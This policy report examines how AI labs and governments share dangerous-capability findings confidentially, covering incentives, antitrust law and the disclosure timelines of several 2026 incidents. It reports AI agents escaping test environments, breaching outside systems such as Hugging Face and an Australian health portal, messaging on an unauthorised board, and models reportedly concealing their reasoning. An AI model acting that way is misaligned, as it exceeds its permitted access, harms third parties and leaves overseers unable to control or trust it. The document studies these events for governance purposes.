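# Confidential sharing of dangerous-capability findings between rival AI labs and government

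## What a protected channel is and what passes through it

A protected channel is an arrangement that lets an AI company share what it knows about the dangers of AI models without making it public. The parties agree in advance who may see the information, what they may use it for, whether they may repeat it, and whether they may reveal its source. Sometimes a law backs the agreement. The companies are frontier labs, which develop AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. They share findings, meaning anything a lab learns about a model's dangerous capabilities, weaknesses or misbehaviour, or about attacks on it.

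*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, points out that private firms control most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail, and that governments cannot coordinate a response to a threat they don't know about. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that a lab could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed. Rival labs have a similar problem, because each sees only what the others make public.

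### What frontier labs find out

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is an industry-funded non-profit through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI exchange safety and security findings. Its 2025 announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, sorts these findings into three categories.

Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, offensive hacking, or acting outside human control. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, gave a congressional subcommittee two examples in June 2026. He testified that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, which measures whether an AI agent can find and exploit software flaws on its own, and that a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved a complex simulated network built by the UK AI Security Institute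 (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Both results were already public. Meserole also argued that they were close to a trend visible for nearly two years, so part of the surprise in Washington came from inattention, which a confidential channel will not fix.

The vulnerabilities category covers ways past a model's safeguards. A jailbreak, for example, is an input that gets a model to do something its developer meant it to refuse. Data poisoning means planting material in the training data so that the model later misbehaves.

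Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate a model. A finding about a threat might describe who is attacking, how they are doing it, and what traces they leave. Meserole emphasized adversarial distillation, in which someone copies the capabilities of another company's model, but not its safeguards, by training their own model on its outputs without permission.

Unexpected behaviour fits these categories less neatly, and it produced the most alarming findings of 2026. In July about 1,200 AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) escaped the closed environment of an OpenAI hacking test. Hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, according to *AI Pacing Agreements* by the law firm Holland & Knight. Late that month a testing company called Irregular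 told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had breached systems during its tests. Irregular regarded the breaches as one issue, but *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the four companies disclosed them separately, with Google last.

Many other cases have not become public. In September 2026, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were working through incidents on that scale. Two months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported those fears, drawing on more than two dozen sources. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes the second report more fully. It says the unreleased models are reportedly far more capable than the public ones, and that some reportedly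 conceal their reasoning or give misleading explanations of it. Outsiders cannot independently check these accounts.

### Three routes, and the alternative of publishing

A finding can travel from lab to lab, from a lab to government, or from government to a lab.

The FMF's agreement covers the lab-to-lab route. Before its members signed the agreement, the Forum had already helped notify researchers at other firms about jailbreaks that Anthropic published and about OpenAI's misuse reports.

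To share findings with government, many developers have voluntary arrangements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. Labs can often decide how much to disclose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy under which one company would "aim to share" relevant information with the authorities if a model posed a serious risk to public safety that the company had not contained. The reviewers marked the policy down for being vague.

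Governments also share information with the labs, because a government can learn things that no single lab can. It may test models from several companies, and its intelligence agencies watch the people who attack them. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking ability and to share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to the agencies.

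The obvious alternative to all three routes is to publish, as labs do in research papers and in system cards, which usually accompany a new model and describe its tests and safeguards. Publication has the large advantage that anyone can check the claim, including people the lab would never have thought to tell, but it also informs attackers. A system card usually appears when the lab is ready to release the model, which is late for those who need time to prepare, and it covers the lab's own model rather than a rival's.

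The harm from publishing a finding depends on which part is published. A statement that a model has a dangerous capability is of little use to an attacker compared with the method used to elicit it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, where even competitors benefit from working together, but warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. The FMF likewise plans to circulate some tools and resources that it considers too sensitive for public release, according to *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*.

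A lab can publish part of a finding and send the rest through a channel. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) applies this approach to models that labs use in-house. Its proposed disclosures could go into public system cards or non-public reports to regulators, such as those that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI require. A channel is useful only for the non-public part. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which scores companies on the promises they made in 2023, accordingly counts information as shared with other companies only if it goes beyond what the lab has told the public.

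### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes the three activities in its title along four dimensions. People often use the three terms interchangeably.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
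| Direction | Between all parties | One way, usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning together and preventing harm | Giving authorities awareness and oversight | Containing the damage and repairing it |
| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | The company's own teams and the affected parties |

Sharing is usually voluntary and depends on trust. A lab that expects a fine, a lawsuit or a lost advantage will say less. Reporting usually happens under a law, regulation or agreement, when an event meets defined criteria. Response is the work of stopping the harm. The affected developer normally leads it, and outside lawyers, technical consultants or government agencies join if the case is serious.

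The brief therefore recommends keeping sharing forums separate from mandatory reporting, because companies will share less if taking part can trigger a duty to report. It would leave near misses and other minor events to the voluntary channel, since a broad duty to report would bury the serious cases. Tens of thousands of incidents are under investigation, which gives this argument some support. But the Frontier Model Forum's members are also the companies that would have to file the reports, so they benefit from narrow duties. The Forum itself stays out of mandatory reporting, according to its slides with the same title as the brief, prepared for a workshop at the US standards agency NIST.

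*The Closing Window* calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities as well as incidents, which would require a lab to report before anything had gone wrong. The FMF's scheme has no obvious place for such a duty, since it ties formal reports to events and leaves early warnings mostly voluntary. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and cyber security, proposes reporting regimes for AI-enabled attacks, secure channels, and liability protection for labs that disclose, so that defenders do not have to depend on one firm's voluntary disclosure.

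### An invented case: Lab A and Lab B

In a hypothetical case, Lab A has trained a model but not yet released it. Its testers give the model a dangerous task divided into stages, such as an attack on the computers that run a water supply, and the model completes most of the stages. To find out how unusual this is, they run the same test on a model from a rival, Lab B, that anyone can use. That model also completes most of the stages.

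Lab A can hold back its own model while it works on safeguards. The problem in Lab B's model is more urgent because that model is already in public use and Lab A has no control over it. Lab A also does not know whether Lab B has noticed the problem or whether anyone has exploited it.

Lab B has the most immediate use for the finding, because it can change its model or tighten the safeguards. It would need to know which version the testers used, which stages the model completed, and whether the safeguards interfered. It would also need enough of the method to reproduce the result, since a bare warning from a competitor is easy to dismiss. It would not need to know about Lab A's unreleased model.

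The other labs would want to know whether their own models can do the same. A good description of the test would let them find out without learning Lab B's name or Lab A's score. But if the test is good enough to bring out the ability, someone may also learn from it how to use that ability. A summary would be safer to circulate, though the labs that received it might miss the problem in their own models.

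A government tester such as CAISI would need the fullest account. The company policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives a reasonable list of what to include: the model characteristics relevant to the risk, the design and results of the evaluation, any checks on their robustness, and the plans for reducing the danger. The tester would also need the names of both labs and Lab A's intended release date. Without Lab B's name, it might think the danger will arrive with Lab A's model, when it is already here. With the full account, it could repeat the test and try it on models from companies outside any sharing agreement.

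In this example, the water utilities and the makers of their software would have to defend against the harm. Defenders need to know what kind of attack to expect, what to repair first and how long they have. The model's name would not help them much, and sharing the testers' method would add risk for little benefit. Defenders are also the easiest recipients to forget. The FMF warns in its brief that information can fail to reach those who most need it when nobody has the job of receiving it, and the Forum's agreement at first covered only its member companies.

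Under the FMF's definitions, telling any of these parties would count as information sharing, because no incident has taken place. If someone used Lab B's model in an attack, Lab B would have to respond to the incident and might have a legal duty to report it. Lab A's position would be less clear, since it would hold useful evidence about an incident involving another company's product.

### How the channels developed

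The first dedicated body dates from 2023, and most of the government and non-profit proposals followed in 2026.

- **26 July 2023.** Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI found the FMF, on the date that Anthropic (2023) gives. The joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, promises "trusted, secure mechanisms" for sharing information among companies and governments.
- **28 March 2025.** The Frontier Model Forum announces that all its members have signed an information-sharing agreement.
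- **2 June 2026.** President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which also calls for an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" to coordinate the discovery and repair of software flaws. The same day the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) announces the Frontier Security Institute, a go-between for AI developers and national security bodies.
- **September 2026.** The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports, from unnamed sources, that the three companies plan a safety standards body of their own.
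- **29 September 2026.** Six companies sign the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under its terms, which the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* summarises, they will meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices.
- **9 November 2026.** Governments, companies and non-profits sign the Paris call. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) they agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations. The non-binding text also provides for early warning of serious cyber and AI control incidents, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*
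- **3 December 2026.** US officials and the Accord's signatories set dates for its first steps, among them an internal monitoring team and an external auditor at each company by the end of the year, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports.

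## Why labs hold findings back

Frontier labs have several reasons to keep a finding to themselves, and most would remain even if competition law, the subject of the next section, allowed every exchange. In its brief, the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges the fear of penalties, lawsuits and lost advantage, and adds that uncertainty about what companies may legally share can also undermine an exchange. This is close to a joint statement of motive because the Forum is the labs' own organisation. Individual labs seldom explain why they withheld a particular finding, so much of what others say about their reasons is inference.

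### Revealing the lab's own progress

A finding about a dangerous capability also reveals how good the model is. A competitor can use the finding to estimate what the lab has built and how soon the lab might release it.

OpenAI's explanation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how disclosing a finding can give competitors information about a lab's models. The company had to disclose that an unreleased research model was responsible for most of the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) compares that model in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. It also states that before the incident OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, a difficult hacking test, so competitors can work out that the models had answered the other 700, or 78 per cent, at least once. OpenAI's longer technical report mentions that another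 model, which got into the company's own systems, came from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next release. OpenAI was under heavy public pressure when it published these details. A lab that makes a similar discovery without that pressure has much less reason to reveal so much to competitors.

Some labs have said that they publish less because of competition across the field. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, 2023) collects such statements. Anthropic had written that it rarely published work on capabilities because it did not want to speed up AI progress, and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, had suggested that the industry's habit of open publication might have to end. The worry is that news of an advance makes other companies hurry and take less care. A lab that only wanted to protect its lead would also publish less, so outsiders can't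 tell the two motives apart.

Wasil and colleagues also point out that labs often have a commercial interest in publishing, since impressive results attract investors and staff. A lab therefore has much more reason to announce that its model is powerful than that its safeguards failed.

### Making claims about a rival's model

A lab will have trouble convincing people that a competitor's model is dangerous, because the warning would look even more self-serving than one about its own model. Labs already meet suspicion when they warn about their own models. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* (2026), for example, allowed that Anthropic's marketing for Mythos might be heavy on spin and deliberately frightening.

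The Frontier Security Institute, which wants to pass on such information for the labs, makes the stronger claim on its website that labs "cannot speak publicly about competitor capabilities". The Institute benefits if people believe this, and it names no lab that has said so.

The disclosures of 2026 show how easily a report about safety turns into a comparison between companies. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) commended OpenAI for publishing its report, then listed the ways in which Anthropic's own incidents differed, nearly all of them flattering to Anthropic. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google emphasised that Gemini had stopped each time, and Meta emphasised that its model had not escaped from a secure test. The article contrasted Gemini with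 Anthropic's Claude, which it said had not stopped. That is only partly right, since Anthropic reported that its newest model did stop and an older one carried on.

A lab that published a finding about a rival would add to this kind of ranking. It is reasonable to predict that the rival could retaliate with findings of its own.

Contracts may also discourage labs from reporting findings. A lab often has to test a rival's model as a customer, under the rival's terms of use. If those terms restrict testing or what a competitor may do with the results, the lab can't report the finding without admitting that it broke them. How often this has kept a lab silent is unknown. A model's safeguards may also obstruct testing. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company submitted records of the attack to commercial models for analysis and the providers' safeguards blocked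 the requests. Testers who want to measure a rival model's hacking ability would have to send it similar material.

### Helping attackers

Labs openly say that they withhold some findings to protect other organisations, and they can usually point to one that publication would hurt. Anthropic promised to release a lightly redacted transcript of one incident but withheld the others to protect the organisations involved. OpenAI's technical report refers to one affected service only as "Organization 1".

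Wasil and colleagues also argue that uncertainty about the danger favours waiting, because a lab can still publish later but can't take information back once it is public.

The argument for withholding findings works well for a method that attackers could copy. It is much weaker for a warning that someone's system is exposed, because the owner stays unprotected for as long as the lab waits.

### Regulators, lawsuits and bad press

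A lab that discloses an incident can face investigation and public criticism, as OpenAI did in Australia. In June 2026 one of its agents gained unauthorised access to a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI notified Services Australia, which runs the scheme, on 10 September. Australia opened an investigation, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese publicly criticised the company while at the United Nations General Assembly, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised in person to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*.

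The consequences continued into November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) says the incident strengthened the government's case for dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027. A minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach after a senator asked for them. Journalists also obtained OpenAI's original notice. A lab considering a private message to a government would have to assume the public may eventually read it.

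Withholding a finding, however, protects a lab from investigation and criticism only if nobody finds out. Much of the Australian criticism was about the delay. Albanese complained that there had been no notification until 10 September. Prompt notice would probably still have led to an investigation, but he would have had less to complain about.

Lawsuits are a less certain threat. Hugging Face reported the July intrusion to law enforcement before it knew that OpenAI's models were behind it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* predicted that the case would raise questions about liability. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had meant no harm, but another victim might have been more willing to sue.

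A lab that discloses a finding when the law does not clearly require it to also takes on these risks voluntarily. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* suggested that Europe's reporting rules might not cover the unreleased model that carried out most of the attack.

### The explanations labs gave in 2026

When labs explained particular delays in 2026, they did not mention competitors or lawsuits. Google said it had no need to announce its incident because its safety checks had worked as intended, ETV Bharat reported. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry it had wanted more facts before informing the organisations affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Similarly, when other AI executives were pressing OpenAI for details about Hugging Face in July, it promised to publish a technical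 report once its review was complete but gave no date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

Google's explanation is the weaker of the two. Gemini stopped only after it had entered the systems of real companies, and other labs could have learned from the incident even though it ended harmlessly.

OpenAI's reason has some support. The Frontier Model Forum warns in its brief that tight deadlines requiring a company to have already worked out the cause produce premature and unreliable reports. But Kwon gave up this defence at the inquiry, saying OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". The Forum's advice and Kwon's are compatible if the first notice covers only what happened and when, and an explanation of the cause follows.

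These public explanations can't establish the labs' motives. A company gains nothing by admitting that it kept quiet to protect its lead, so not mentioning that motive is weak evidence that the company didn't have it. Critics who infer that motive usually have no access to the decisions.

### The debate over unpublished safety research

The same pressures affect research that doesn't involve an incident, such as a new way to detect deception in a model or evidence that a popular safeguard doesn't work. People who want labs to publish more of this work argue that outside researchers can find mistakes in it, reproduce it and build on it. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge these benefits and that secrecy can shut out the people best placed to find flaws.

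They worry more about careless developers. If nine out of ten groups building advanced AI are cautious, the tenth is the most likely to push ahead with a dangerous system, and open publication helps it as much as the others. They therefore recommend that each lab set up a review board from its safety and security teams and complete a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before it publishes. They also propose storing findings in private repositories with a time stamp. A researcher could presumably use the time stamp to prove they had the result first, which would remove one reason to rush to publish.

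Private exchange between labs offers a compromise, because a company's lawyers and press office might approve sharing a result with a few other labs even when they would refuse to publish it. Sceptics reply that outsiders can't judge how well such an exchange works. For instance, the full text of the Frontier Model Forum's agreement is not public, so outsiders can't check how members enforce it.

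The compromise also suits warnings better than research. A warning is useful if it reaches the few people who can act on it, whereas research improves when many people read and criticise it. An exchange among the largest companies leaves out university researchers and independent groups.

### A small model of the incentive

Simple arithmetic shows why labs may stay silent even when they would all be better off sharing their findings. Suppose each of *n* labs has one finding. A lab that discloses its finding suffers harm *c*, which combines all the harms described above, and each of the other labs gains a benefit *b*.

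Suppose each lab that discloses a finding gives every other lab a benefit *b* and leaves itself worse off by *c*. If *k* of the other labs disclose, a lab ends up with *kb* − *c* if it discloses its own finding and *kb* if it doesn't. It is therefore better off by *c* if it stays silent, however many others disclose.

Take five labs and a benefit of 1. The table gives one lab's result at three different costs.

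| What happens | *c* = 1 | *c* = 3 | *c* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab discloses alone | −1 | −3 | −5 |
| All five labs disclose | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| The lab stays silent while the other four disclose | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| All five labs stay silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a lab loses 3 by disclosing a finding. If it discloses alone, it gets nothing back to offset that loss. If all five labs disclose, each receives 4 from the others, for a net gain of 1. Every lab prefers this to none disclosing, but each would do better still by receiving the 4 and disclosing nothing. If the loss from disclosing is 5, every lab ends up worse off by 1 even if all five disclose. In general, an exchange can benefit its members only if *c* is less than (*n* − 1)*b*, where *c* is a lab's loss from disclosing, *n* is the number of labs, and *b* is the benefit each lab gets from another lab's disclosure.

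A protected channel can help by reducing *c*, the lab's loss from sharing a finding, for example by concealing which lab supplied it. Reducing *c* from 5 to 3 makes sharing worthwhile when it wasn't before.

The channel still has to stop members from receiving findings without sharing their own. One way is to permanently exclude any lab that withholds findings. Let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a lab gives to the next round compared with the present one. At a cost of 3, continued membership is worth 1 per round, or 1/(1 − *δ*) in total. A lab that cheats gets 4 once and nothing afterwards, so membership is the better choice if *δ* is at least 3/4. In general, *δ* must be at least *c*/((*n* − 1)*b*), so lowering the cost of disclosure also makes reciprocity easier to maintain. Cutting the cost to 1, for example, lowers the threshold to 1/4.

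Excluding a lab for withholding a finding works only if the other members know it has done so, but from outside, a lab that is hiding a finding looks exactly like one that hasn't found anything. This is probably the hardest problem for any voluntary channel.

The model also assumes that all the labs have equally useful findings. In practice, the leading lab may have the most to share but learn the least from the others. If only two of its four partners have findings useful to it, the leader gains 2 but loses 3, so it would rather leave.

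Disclosure can also benefit people outside the exchange. Suppose the lab that makes a disclosure loses 5 and the other labs gain 4 in total, so the labs won't make it. If governments and the defenders of vulnerable systems would gain another 3, the total benefit is 7 and the disclosure is worth making for society as a whole. This is the basic economic argument for a legal duty to report. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches, which was a sensible position to take before an annoyed parliament. In the model, a lab also has a selfish reason to support such a duty, since a duty that binds its rivals removes the disadvantage of disclosing alone.

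Economists found the same problem in cybersecurity two decades earlier. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) showed that firms can reach a given level of security at lower cost by sharing information, but that each is tempted to withhold its own and rely on what the others share. Firms in the model also spend less on security once they share, so under some conditions sharing leaves them less secure. By analogy, labs that count on warnings from rivals might do less testing themselves.

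Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, were more optimistic. In their model, sharing and spending on security reinforce each other, and sharing is more valuable when firms sell similar products, as frontier labs do. But the firms in the model share information about security breaches and how to prevent them, which does not help a competitor build a better product. A finding about an AI model's capabilities might help a competitor do that, so the result applies more readily to jailbreaks and attacks than to capabilities of concern.

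### The 2026 incidents, date by date

The 2026 incidents in which labs' AI agents reached outside systems without authorisation provide a rough test of these ideas. The dates for Hugging Face and for Anthropic's cases come from the companies' own accounts. The Medicare dates come mainly from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, as Information Age reports them. The rows for Meta and Google rely on press statements from the companies and from Irregular, the testing contractor. In every row, "knew" means the lab had identified the outside breach, which is later than the first sign that something was wrong.

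| Case | Event | Lab knew | Lab told the affected party or government | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, after an alert on 19 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, by the Australian government |
| Anthropic and three organisations | April at the earliest | 23–24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
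| Meta | Date not given | Late July at the latest, from Irregular | Date not given | 5 August |
| Google and three companies | May | Late July at the latest, from Irregular | Date not given, though Google says it told the companies and the authorities | 18 September, after a newspaper report |

### Unwilling or unaware

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it connected its agents to the intrusion, and it told the public a day later. This was fast, but OpenAI had little to gain from silence, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and its investigators had found traces that led back to OpenAI. The case is weak evidence of how OpenAI would handle a breach that nobody else could discover.

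The more important delay came earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June an alert led staff to a hacking test that was behaving strangely, but the employees on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled another incident on 5 July did not understand the significance of the agents' communications with each other. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some signs and failed to act on others. The Next Web wrote that OpenAI knew about the problem in late May.

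Both descriptions are defensible, because some employees knew and the people in charge apparently did not. The evidence points to a failure to recognise the danger and pass the information up. An agreement with other labs could not have fixed that, because the people who would have sent the warning did not yet see a reason to.

OpenAI did share one finding quickly. On 6 July, a day after it began investigating the incident, it told JFrog, a software supplier, about a flaw in JFrog's product. Security teams have long reported such flaws privately to the manufacturer, but they had no equally familiar routine for telling other labs that AI agents were getting out of their tests.

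The Medicare case has the clearest evidence of a lab knowing about a breach and waiting to report it. The public announcement came 97 days after the breach. For the first 54 days, OpenAI either had not noticed the breach or had not recorded it. Its security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing past training and test runs, but OpenAI then waited at least 29 days before writing to Services Australia. The last 14 days, between that notice and the public announcement, passed on the Australian side.

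OpenAI may have waited those 29 days because it wanted more facts, as it says, but the delay is still hard to justify, because Services Australia could have begun checking its own systems with very little information. On 26 August, in the middle of this period, OpenAI published its technical report on Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis, but only of events between 7 and 13 July. There was an innocent reason for this limit, since many of the key events fell in that week, but it excluded the June breach in Australia from the review.

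The government was slow as well. OpenAI had sent its notice to an address for tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia read it for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials. Government staff also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to announce it themselves. OpenAI has since informed more than 100 organisations about its agents' activities, according to Information Age, so having the right contact addresses will matter in other cases too.

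Anthropic's delay was almost entirely due to not noticing the incidents. The earliest dated from April, but it only began looking on 23 July. It found all three within a day, sent out notices three days later and published on 30 July. The two organisations it could reach had not detected anything, so Anthropic revealed breaches that it might have been able to hide. Disclosure still hurt Anthropic less than it hurt OpenAI, which had gone first and taken the worst of the publicity. In the model's terms, OpenAI's disclosure had reduced *c* for Anthropic. ETV Bharat notes that Anthropic later reported a fourth incident after a researcher had resigned over safety concerns, but the order of events does not establish that the resignation made the company report it.

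Meta made its disclosure on 5 August, soon after Irregular notified the labs. Without a date for the event or for Meta's notice to those affected, it is impossible to say whether the company delayed.

Google is the clearest example of a lab that chose not to tell the public. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Google confirmed its breaches about seven weeks after Irregular's notice, and only after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) accused Google in its headline of keeping quiet "for months". That accusation is fair only if Google knew about the breaches well before Irregular's notice, and the public record does not show when it first knew.

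Google's conduct also resembles what supporters of confidential channels recommend. It says it told the three companies and the authorities, but it did not tell the public. If it gave those notices promptly, the people who most needed the information had it. Google has not said when it gave them, so outsiders can't check. They have to rely on a lab's word whenever it gives notice privately and leaves no public record.

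### Whether an earlier warning to other labs could have helped

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted its rival Anthropic to start a review two days later. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found its own incidents the next day. It notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular had told the other labs by the end of the month. OpenAI's announcement may therefore have led indirectly to the warnings Google and Meta received, although Irregular has not said what prompted its notices.

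Anthropic did not need much information to act, and did so five weeks before OpenAI's full technical report came out. The announcement was also easy to believe, since a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing story about itself. A private warning about a competitor's model would have been harder to believe.

Anthropic says it started its review in response to OpenAI's public disclosure, although both companies had signed the Frontier Model Forum's agreement more than a year before. One may also have contacted the other privately.

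If OpenAI had warned the other labs in late May, when its own team first saw agents reaching the internet, the organisations affected by Anthropic's April incidents could have learned of them about eight weeks sooner, assuming Anthropic reacted as quickly as it did in July. Irregular could also have corrected its tests in June. The warning would have come too late to prevent Anthropic's earliest breaches and probably most or all of Google's in May.

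Even this estimate is generous. The Hugging Face incident arose in OpenAI's own test environment, so a warning about it would not have pointed to Irregular. Anthropic might also have paid less attention to a vague confidential message than to a widely reported story.

The best chance of preventing a breach came in April. If Anthropic had noticed its first case then and told Irregular, the contractor could have fixed the shared problem before Google's tests in May. Anthropic already had the evidence in its transcripts, and it admits that both it and Irregular could have reviewed their records more thoroughly. A lab that noticed such a case would have had good reason to tell its contractor, even if it didn't want to tell its rivals.

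## What competition law forbids and allows

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, limits what rival companies may tell each other and, more strictly, what they may agree to do. Labs often cite it as a reason for keeping findings to themselves. How good a reason it is depends on whether they want to exchange facts, such as a warning that a safeguard has failed, or agree to slow down, for example by delaying their next models until the safeguard works. American law is far more tolerant of exchanging facts, but much of the public argument in 2026 did not distinguish between the two.

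### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Nearly all business contracts restrain trade a little, so the Supreme Court reads the section as banning only unreasonable restraints. The section also applies only to agreements, so a lab that decides on its own to hold back a model it thinks is dangerous does not violate it, even if the lab hopes its rivals will do the same.

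Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal in themselves, or "per se". Holland & Knight lists price fixing, dividing up markets, rigging bids and restricting output. A plaintiff only has to prove that the rivals made the agreement, and the rivals can't defend it by citing good motives or harmless results. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held that this was illegal per se, even though higher fees might have given the defendants better lawyers.

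Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the rule of reason. In *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the Supreme Court set out a procedure in which the plaintiff first has to show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, perhaps by giving customers a better product. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have brought the same benefit.

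Safety is hard to use as a justification under this procedure because courts weigh benefits to competition, not benefits to society in general. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society had forbidden its members to compete on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because it amounted to saying that competition itself was unreasonable.

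A court could well treat an agreement between labs to delay their models as a restriction on output and condemn it per se. Holland & Knight contrasts such an agreement with a joint investment in safety research that leaves each lab to set its own timetable, which a court would view much more favourably. Exchanging facts about a jailbreak does not restrict output, so a court would normally apply the rule of reason if someone challenged the exchange. The labs might not need a safety defence, because there would be little harm to competition to justify.

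Customers and competitors harmed by an illegal agreement can sue for three times their losses, which helps explain why company lawyers are cautious even about conduct that is probably legal.

### When an exchange becomes evidence of collusion

Competitors may exchange a good deal of information without breaking the law. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted that even exchanging price data can sometimes make a market more competitive, and told courts to consider the structure of the industry and the nature of the information.

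An information exchange can itself violate competition law if it lets companies predict each other's plans so well that they stop competing hard. It can also be evidence of a secret agreement. Companies that fix prices seldom write the agreement down, so plaintiffs try to prove it from what the companies told each other and what they did next.

Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a July 2026 ruling in which the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived a lawsuit accusing Atlantic City casino hotels of fixing room rates through shared pricing software. The plaintiffs allege that the hotels supplied current, private data on prices and occupancy, knew that their competitors were doing the same, and mostly followed the software's recommendations, even when this seemed to go against their own interests. The court decided only that the allegations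 were plausible enough for the case to continue. A year earlier another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, had upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas hotels, so the legal boundary is uncertain.

An exchange between labs would look worst if it covered current, private commercial plans and the labs then behaved alike. The labs can't do much about how few leading companies their industry has. The casino case also suggests that using an intermediary does not fully protect them. The plaintiffs accused the hotels of sending data to the same software supplier, not of sending it directly to each other. Labs that gave their release dates to a common intermediary could face the same accusation if it passed those dates on.

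Innocent exchanges can create suspicious patterns too. If Lab A warns the other labs about a serious flaw and all of them postpone a release, a plaintiff could argue that the warning was a signal to slow down. Legal commentary on Mondaq, a site that republishes such material, recommends defining a collaboration narrowly, limiting sensitive exchanges and keeping each company's decisions independent. It would also help if each lab recorded why it decided to wait.

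### Five messages from Lab A to Lab B

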